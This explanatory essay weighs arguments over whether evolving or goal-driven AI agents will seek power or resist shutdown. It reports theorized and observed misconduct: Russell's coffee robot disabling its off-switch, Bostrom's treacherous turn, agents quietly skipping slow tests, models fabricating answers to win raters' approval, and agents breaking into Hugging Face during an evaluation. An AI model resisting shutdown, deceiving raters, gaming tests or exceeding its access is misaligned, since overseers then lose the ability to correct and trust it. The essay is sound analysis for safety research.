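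All this could make AI evolve much faster than animals do. Useful variants would appear more often, and a trait could spread between lineages without one lineage having to replace the others. But developers can use the same shortcuts to change agents faster than breeders can change animals. A company can often update every copy of an agent that runs on its own servers overnight, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

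### Danger before human-level intelligence

Evolving software, like the evolving robots that Eiben and colleagues describe, might not have to be clever to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life when they first filled the air with oxygen. Müller and colleagues therefore think that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

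Software, like those robots, could compete with people for resources. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that an efficient self-replicating system would "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive.

The examples show that a simple organism can do great damage, but they are weaker evidence of how soon a simple AI agent could. Rabies became good at manipulating mammals through a long history of infecting them. An agent that companies have selected for years because it keeps people talking has had a lot of similar practice, but an agent evolved to solve puzzles in a sealed computer has had none. The warning about resources also depends on people not cutting off the computers and electricity that growth needs.

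### Why imperfect containment could backfire

Widespread use of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria, because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will similarly favor the AI that resists it, unless the control is completely effective.

Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading across the internet, and ten of them happen to be undetectable by the software used to remove them. The software deletes 99.9% of the copies it can detect, leaving about 1,000 of those and the ten undetectable ones, which now make up about 1% of the population instead of 0.001%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the software runs again, undetectable copies will make up about 91% of what is left. The software will then be unable to remove most of the remaining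 copies, even though it deleted nearly every copy it could detect both times.

This argument is sound if three conditions hold. Some copies must already be able to evade the software, or become able to before the last one disappears. Their offspring must inherit the ability. The copies must also be able to multiply between attempts to remove them, which no simulated agent can do if people control all the copying. That is why Müller and colleagues want people to have complete control over reproduction. People can also change their methods between attempts, as doctors do when they switch drugs.

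### Major transitions in evolution

The PNAS paper's subtitle warns of "a new major transition in evolution", an idea that Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. A major transition is a rare change in how life stores and passes on information, or in what counts as an individual. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies. Evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks's Open Forum article *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

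Müller and colleagues see early signs of another. AI systems are growing more complex, developers have found new ways to pass on traits, and teams of agents are starting to act as single units. But the researchers also accept that AI can't yet maintain itself and that people still limit how freely it evolves, The Brighter Side of News reports.

Brooks is not convinced that these signs amount to a major transition, because the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. In his view, a new realm of intelligent life would qualify, as would a partnership in which humans and machines evolved together into a new kind of individual.

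The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI may come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as a unit. Complex cells began in a similar way, when one microbe started living inside another.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how an outside rule can make selection act on a pair. Researchers grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. The faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds when the researchers chose the survivors at random, but both kinds persisted when they kept the mixtures with the most even balance of colours. Rainey suggests that a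 society could do the same to people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copying the software on parents' devices to their children's.

People might not control the result. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its nucleus, which holds most of the genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. But Hochberg says in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since the parts also lost some autonomy in past transitions, and those transitions led to more stable forms of life.

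Selection on families would be very slow. If a human generation lasts 25 years, a trait with a 5% advantage would take about 2,350 years to spread from 1% to half of the population. Rainey's newer paper describes how selection could act faster on companies. If an AI system held all of a company's knowledge and routines, its owners could copy it to start new companies, and the copies might favour employees who did what the system told them. No agent would have to escape, because people would make every copy.

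### A test for an evolutionary loop

Regulators would need some way to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS published in July, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for five properties. The table applies them to an ordinary coding agent at a software company. The agent can run commands, install software, start temporary helper agents, and edit a file of notes that it reads at the start of each job.

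| Property | Does the coding agent have it? |
|---|---|
| It can copy itself or start new instances without a person | Partly. It starts helpers, but they stop when the job ends |
| Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions | Yes. Each new session reads the notes that earlier ones left |
| Something produces variation, such as rewriting or retraining | Yes. It edits its notes and writes new tools |
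| Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, tests or sales | Yes, but mostly through people, who keep what seems to work |
| It can act on its surroundings | Yes. It can run commands and reach the internet |

The agent fully meets four of the five properties, and thousands of ordinary products would probably meet about as many. Rana and Singh don't say how many properties are too many, and counting them wouldn't show how they fit together. Evolution requires that the thing that varies is also the thing that gets copied, and that the differences affect how many copies are made. In this agent, the notes vary and people copy them.

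Suppose one agent writes in its notes that it should skip the slow tests. It finishes jobs sooner, so a manager copies its notes to agents on ten other projects. Some of those agents drop the instruction and take longer, so the manager replaces their notes with the faster version. Before long, most of the company's agents skip the slow tests, although nobody asked them to and no agent set out to deceive anyone. This is still a breeder scenario, because the manager does the copying. It would become an ecosystem if the agents could rent their own servers and start new agents with the same notes.

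Rana and Singh would forbid that last step. They want developers to release an agent only if it can't acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of where each prompt, memory and tool came from, which would let the company trace the bad instruction back to the project where it started.

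## The argument that capable agents seek power without evolving

An agent that never reproduces could still resist shutdown. If it can plan, and can foresee that it won't finish its task if someone switches it off, it has a reason to stay on. Staying on is an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. Several researchers argue that such goals will lead capable agents to seek power, whatever people ask them to do.

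### From a chess robot to a general claim

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it play, so it would try to break into other machines. It would also resist changes to its goal, just as an agent that loves books would not let an arsonist turn it into one that burns them.

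The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still share many instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked calling these "drives" because an agent can pursue them without feeling any urge. People, for example, have no drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would upset their other plans.

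An agent with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again and acquires more resources to check with. It would continue only if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do, and those conditions don't hold in most real situations. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may not find more resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to gather them or has equally powerful rivals.

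### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the argument with a robot that fetches coffee in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy world, the robot earns a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will act, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%, and the robot loses no reward for pressing it. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

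Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, compared this to worrying about cars without brakes. He thought people would have to be very stupid to build such a robot without putting safeguards in its goal, and he noted that it would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is a bad plan for a robot if those people can fight back. Russell replied that, in the world he had defined, pressing the button was still the best plan.

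In that world, a penalty worth 2% of a cup of coffee would be enough to make the robot leave the button alone. But designers would need a penalty for every harmful shortcut, including the ones they hadn't thought of, and a more capable robot would find more of them. Russell also argued that companies already give powerful systems the wrong goals. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer chose content to maximise clicks. Russell took this as an admission that maximising clicks had been a mistake, though the company had been able to correct it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

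Russell's remedy is to build robots that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If it announces the plan and lets the owner switch it off when the plan is bad, it expects 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reports that Russell's team found this pattern in a formal model, where a robot with a fixed objective disabled its switch and an uncertain one accepted shutdown. The remedy depends on the robot staying uncertain and the owner judging plans well, but it means that resisting shutdown doesn't help with every goal an agent could have.

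### Why a weak agent would look harmless

To protect itself from shutdown, an agent has to know that people can shut it down, foresee the consequences, and find a way to prevent the shutdown that works. Hintze's block-catching creatures can do none of this. Neither can AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human but deals only with positions on a board and has no information about the computer it runs on. Omohundro's robot would need a broad understanding of the world to become dangerous, and more skill at chess wouldn't provide it. Bostrom expects instrumental goals to predict an agent's behaviour better as its intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise them.

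If he is right, tests on weak agents could be misleading. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a future in which everyone has learned from years of driverless cars and military robots that smarter machines have fewer accidents. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox. It becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which the system behaves well while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

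An agent could switch suddenly from cooperating to rebelling. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 points to it, a successful rebellion 100 and a failed one nothing. Rebelling is then worth, on average, 100 points times its chance of success, so the agent cooperates until that chance passes 10%. It behaves the same at 1% as at 9%, so testers who watch only its behaviour see no warning trend.

An AI system can make a treacherous turn without having planned it. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the only way it can do this is to be helpful and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more reliably. Its goal has stayed the same throughout, and it was not pretending when it was helpful.

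This argument is hard to test because good behaviour in weak agents can't count against it. Safe and dangerous agents would both behave well while they were weak. But the argument does predict that some agents of middling ability will misjudge their chances, rebel too early and fail where people can see it. Agents could turn on people without any warning only if they had become good at hiding such plans by the time they started making them.

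### The power-seeking theorem in a toy world

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument in words. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove part of the claim mathematically. A small example illustrates the core of their result. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose one of three others. Each final state has a reward, and the agent picks the state with the highest reward.

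Suppose we know nothing about the four rewards except that chance draws each one independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward:

P(shutting down is best) = 1/4

P(staying on is best) = 3/4

If staying on led to 999 final states, it would be best 99.9% of the time.

The proof counts the ways to assign rewards to states, so it doesn't need random draws. Four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. The count is the same for any four different numbers, and this is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour staying on.

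They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent collects if it starts in state s and acts perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The 3/4 equals the earlier probability because, with rewards spread this way, the chance that shutdown's reward falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The chance that it falls below the best of the other three rewards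 is therefore the average value of that best reward.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The result about shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that maximised only the reward from its next step would not tend to avoid shutdown in a world where each choice led to one next state.

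Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the toy world, an agent that picks the best final state 60% of the time and otherwise picks one at random stays on in three quarters of cases, but so does an agent that always picks at random. The count therefore can't show that better planning makes an agent more dangerous, and that claim still rests on Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning.

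### Random rewards and real training

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem covers only perfect behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so nobody should expect a random one.

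A trained agent's goal may also differ from its reward. During training, software uses the reward to adjust the agent, which may end up aiming at something else, or at nothing very definite. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that trained agents will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Turner has since called it a mistake to treat reward as what a trained agent pursues.

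The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and the argument as a whole in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about what the agent will do. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her across the street or commit one of many crimes against her, such as robbery, blackmail or murder. Even if the person prefers to help, most rearrangements of their values would favour a crime. That doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random. Thorstad thinks reasonably good training doesn't either.

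Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, which is as harmless as shutdown but has many states, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. If ten of these replace the toy world's one shutdown state, the best reward lies in Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases (77%), so the theorem's logic implies that most agents will go there and stay. A defender can answer that a sensible agent would see all ten states as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but points out that accepting this means abandoning the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

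This objection is strong against the 75% figure, which depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It is weaker against the informal argument, because an agent with a goal in the outside world, such as delivering coffee, can do more towards it while it is on, whichever division the modeller chooses.

But Thorstad denies that an agent will pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophe whose probability Carlsmith estimated would require agents to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An agent could want some resources without seeking nearly that much power.

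In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is an instrumental goal, using a model in which an agent can rank final outcomes in any order. But he also proves that the idea often yields no prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power can require knowing something about its goals. For instance, a fortune and a seat in parliament both bring power, but which is more useful depends on the agent's goals. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. If it could bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could serve it better, whatever its goals were.

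Tarsney's result implies that instrumental goals help little in predicting what most of today's agents will do, but help more with far more powerful agents. He adds that a default tendency to seek power would matter even though training can change it, because developers would have to be confident they had removed it before releasing an agent. He is unsure whether that will be difficult.

### Goals that fit only the training world

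Training influences which goals an agent acquires, but it doesn't reliably instil the intended one. Thorstad describes an experiment from 2022 in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. As long as keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good way to open chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake then scores as well as one that values only open chests, so training doesn't favour either. When the researchers put their agent in worlds full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

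The reward in that experiment was correct, unlike in reward hacking. In a case of reward hacking that Thorstad mentions, an agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Better rewards can fix the tomato problem, but the key collector also needed a wider range of training worlds.

Simulated agents are especially prone to this problem because every simulation leaves things out. If nobody tries to switch an agent off during training, for instance, the reward can't penalize resistance. The agent may then behave perfectly in every test that also leaves out shutdown, without any deception, and still have a goal that makes shutdown worth avoiding.

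The key collector was a very simple agent, and Thorstad argues that the problem shrinks as training becomes broader. Current language models can easily explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. Thorstad also tested an example from Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with this task. It refused on moral grounds to give anyone tumours.

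Answers like this show that language models can understand what people mean, which removes one source of error. They are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave, since it can explain a rule without following it. Thorstad wrote in June 2026 that no known example came close to the degree of failure the catastrophe requires. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, but the models behind those agents could surely have explained why breaking in was wrong.

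### Agents with borrowed goals

Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind a system with one lasting goal. Preston Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that today's language models have no such goal. A model works on one user's goal for a while, then on the next user's. Estep compares this to a river, which always contains water but never the same water for long. He thinks models that seem to protect themselves in experiments are imitating people in their training text, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which models would develop their own instrumental goals.

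This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot is secretly planning for the next decade. It is less reassuring about a language-model agent that works on one job for days, because the job gives it a goal for that long. LeCun's point that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has fetched the coffee applies here, so short jobs should be safer than long ones. An agent that resists shutdown because it is imitating characters in novels is as hard to switch off as one that has calculated the benefits of staying on.

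Estep sees a different route to power, in which an agent could gain a great deal of access without seeking it. The companies that run AI models already pursue most of Bostrom's instrumental goals on the models' behalf. They protect the models from theft and interference, improve them, and raise money for computers and electricity. They do so for their own reasons, but this gives AI systems more ability and a growing share of important decisions.

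## The argument that agents bred by people stay tame

The companies that protect and improve AI models also decide which ones to copy and which to discard. Several critics think this makes AI more like livestock than wildlife, and doubt that either evolution or intelligence will turn it against its keepers. Boudry and Friederich make the fullest case for this view in *The Selfish Machine?*, their 2025 reply to Hendrycks.

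### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Puppies vary, they take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't show whether selection will produce wild animals or tame ones.

They separate such cases using an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed treating Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith places each population in a "Darwinian space", which has a dimension for each feature that distinguishes textbook cases of natural selection from marginal ones. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether individuals succeed because of their own traits or through luck. A third is whether a small change in design usually makes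 a small difference to success, since evolution is unlikely to improve a design when most small changes are fatal. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development also sits far from the textbook cases:

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely engineers who expect a change to help |
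| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Who can inherit a new trait | Mostly direct descendants | Any developer who copies the idea |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | Developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to their argument because a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which ones to keep. They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI will undergo natural selection in a broad sense, which covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including breeding. But his prediction that AI will become selfish relies on the effects of selection in the wild, where nobody is choosing.

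This is a fair criticism, because evolving does not automatically make AI selfish. Whether AI becomes tame instead depends on what people select for and how well they do it.

### Breeding for docility

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models qualify, according to Boudry and Friederich, because people decided to build GPT-5, tested it and released it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild.

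Breeders can change an animal's temperament quickly. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) cites an experiment that produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. People have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept such dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to select in much the same way, weeding out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

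But breeders don't always want docility. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They claim that AI will tend to have the traits its breeders reward, and that most breeders have no reason to reward selfishness.

Hendrycks had argued that competition would give them one. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers and lawsuits. For example, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that led to costly settlements and helped bankrupt the airline.

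They admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and nobody fully understands how it reaches its answers. They don't think either difference would give selfish systems an advantage.

The aviation example applies best where buyers bear the risk themselves. Passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash because they would be on board. A company that uses a ruthless trading agent may profit while strangers take the losses, so it has little reason to choose a gentler one unless the law makes it pay for those losses.

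### Goals and drives

Domestication doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument never relied on evolution. Boudry and Friederich left that argument outside the scope of their paper, but Boudry took it up later in *What Does AI Want?*, where he says that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that persist from one situation to the next, belong to a lasting self, and come with a deep impulse to stay alive. A program's goal is a narrow target that somebody has set for a particular context, and a language model does nothing if nobody asks it anything.

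Boudry's main example is chess engines. For decades, programmers have selected them for greater ability, and they now far outplay any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that someone has to program it or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess engines show that skill can grow enormously without producing any ambition. But they lack "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what they are, how people trained them and how they affect the world. Boudry and Friederich expect companies to build systems with this awareness, because such systems will be more powerful.

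An agent with a narrow goal can also be dangerous without any underlying drive, like Russell's coffee robot. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and nobody had bred them to survive.

### AI without a single agent

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people imagine advanced AI as a creature because every intelligence they have met evolved. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he proposes thinking of AI as a resource, a pool of abilities that people can divide up and direct.

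Evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model and keeps the changes that reduce its errors on a task, so it doesn't directly reward a system for lasting longer. Many products also have no single system that could last. Their software may start dozens of specialised models for different steps of a job and stop each one when its step is done. Knowledge can survive without any lasting individual, for example when a fleet of machines pools what each has learned.

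For large projects, Drexler would copy the way organisations work. Some models would draft competing plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, other models would carry out pieces of it with limited authority and resources, and still others would check the results. A more intelligent model would do any of these jobs better without having to run the whole project.

Séb Krier of Google also doubts that one model will do everything. He argues that the idea of a "single genius model" ignores the cost of running a model and the limit on how much text it can handle at once (Krier, 2025). He adds that most human innovations came from cooperation and competition among many people.

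Krier has since criticised Plan A, an optimistic scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, for assuming that AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that its scenario contains many AI systems with many different goals. Boudry thinks this reply misses the point, which was whether even one system has goals coherent enough to make it a unified agent. The group also defended describing AI in terms of drives and motives, saying developers at the leading laboratories do so because it helps them predict what models will do.

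Drexler believes the burden of proof falls on those who think danger is inevitable. They have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. That is a good argument against inevitability, but a forecast depends on which designs people choose, and an agent that finishes a job without waiting for approval will often be faster and cheaper than a committee.

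Drexler doesn't think AI is safe either. He worries most that people will breed systems that are too good at pleasing them, as social media companies did when they selected whatever kept users engaged. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar view. It dismisses the fear that AI will want to enslave people, but warns that a submissive chatbot may confirm a user's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

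### Hintze's plan to breed for kindness

Hintze, who breeds agents for a living, bases much of the optimism in the Scientific American essay on how breeding works. Hintze blames disasters such as the Titanic and Chernobyl on engineers who understood each part of a complex system but not how the parts worked together. AI assembled from many designed parts could fail in the same way. Evolution tests the parts together, so it should weed out bad combinations while they are still harmless.

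Selective breeding helps only with faults that the simulation can reveal. A creature that evolves in a world of falling blocks never meets people, so its behavior there doesn't show how it would treat them.

Hintze's more ambitious idea, for further in the future, is to build virtual worlds that give an evolutionary advantage to kindness, honesty and empathy. Hintze reasons that human morals probably evolved, so artificial ones could too.

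Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a related experiment in 2024, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise. Language-model agents played a game in which each could give up some of its resources to benefit another. After each of ten generations, half the agents survived and passed advice to the newcomers. Under similar rules, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those running on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those running on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so some of the change may have come from the way agents rewrote their strategies rather than from selection.

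Selecting for kindness also requires a way to measure it. If the score depends on how kind an agent seems to people, selection will favour agents that are good at seeming kind. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Batu El and James Zou found in 2025 that training agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting made them behave more harmfully. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) suggests something closer to an upbringing, in which an agent learns from its experience among people how to balance conflicting aims, without anyone prescribing every trade-off in advance.

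People must also punish the right agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that selection favours well-behaved AI only if people target bad behaviour accurately enough. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that behaving badly brings an agent 5% more copies per generation, and that people delete 10% of the badly behaved agents. Each generation, the number of bad agents is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90, or 0.945, while the number of good agents stays the same, so bad behaviour becomes rarer. But if people also delete 6% of the good agents by mistake, the number of good agents is multiplied by 0.94. Bad agents then slowly become a larger share of the population, even though people delete them at a higher rate.

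Even perfect breeding would not address two of Hintze's fears. One is misuse, which Hintze calls a moral question rather than a scientific one, since a scientist's job is to report the truth. The two questions are hard to separate if AI's safety depends on what its breeders choose to reward, because choosing the reward is part of the scientist's job.

The other fear is that society has not decided what it wants AI to do. Machines might eventually do every human job, making their owners richer and everyone else poorer. Tame machines could do this as easily as wild ones, and Hintze considers it a political problem that research on evolving creatures won't solve.

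### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a letter from Boudry criticising *Evolvable AI*, with a reply from its three authors. Boudry accepted Müller and colleagues' distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which closely matches his own between domesticated and feral AI, but he denied that AI was close to going feral.

Müller and colleagues worry that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, erodes the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry disagreed, citing the chess engines. In their reply, Müller and colleagues added that there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

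Shepherds have bred sheepdogs that are both clever and obedient, so the two traits can go together. But no sheepdog is nearly as intelligent as its shepherd, so dog breeding can't show what would happen if the animal became cleverer than the person.

Müller and colleagues also argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which could hide rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but says breeders have always worked this way, breeding dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The method has produced some nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

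This history is less reassuring when a single failure can do great damage. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one job out of 10,000. A tester who watches 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, because 0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 30,000 jobs. If customers then give the agent a million jobs a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. A poisonous potato variety makes some people ill before farmers stop growing it, but a single failure by an agent that controls a power grid could do far more damage.

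The two sides also disagree about who the breeder is. Anyone can download and modify an open-weights model, one whose developer has published its weights. Müller and colleagues think that so many users copying and changing models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to get past filters.

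Boudry replies that breeding doesn't need a central planner. Dog breeds and the crops of medieval Europe came from countless separate decisions. He thinks breeders' different tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. If some breeders produce addictive or malicious agents, he blames human aims, as he does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. He compares calling such agents selfish to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

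Boudry is right that this isn't blind evolution, but a malicious agent would do just as much harm if a person had bred it. Variety among breeders helps only if they want different things. In the market that charged agents for every token, accuracy collapsed even though nobody wanted wrong answers, because the market favoured cheap agents. If most buyers want cheap, fast agents, thousands of independent breeders could push AI in the same direction.

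### Whether models deceive anyone

Boudry objects to calling what language models do "deception". In biology, a deceiver sends a false signal that helps it survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes spread when the deception works. Boudry argues that a language model in use gains no such benefit, and that its apparent deceit is closer to playing a role it learned from human writing. When developers notice such behaviour, they train it out of the next version, so deceit should reduce a model's chances of having successors. As evidence that this works, he cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which measure how well models behave as people intend.

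Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. An agent could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself.

They have the stronger argument on this point, since a false statement can mislead people whatever produced it. Selection can also favor deceit before a model's release, even if nothing rewards it afterwards. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second gives made-up answers, and human raters catch only half of these. The raters approve 70 answers from the first model and 85 from the second, so a developer who builds on the higher-rated model will choose the second. Developers could remove this advantage by checking the answers against a key, but many tasks don't have one.

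A more calculating agent might understand how people select AI and hide its selfish aims in order to be selected. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because the agent would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide its aims. This rebuts the claim that evolution produces the selfishness, but it doesn't cover an agent that acquires a bad aim by accident during training. They accept that their argument does not rule out catastrophes of that kind.

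### The precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues began their reply with the precautionary principle, as governments stated it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues argued that the only acceptable approach is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

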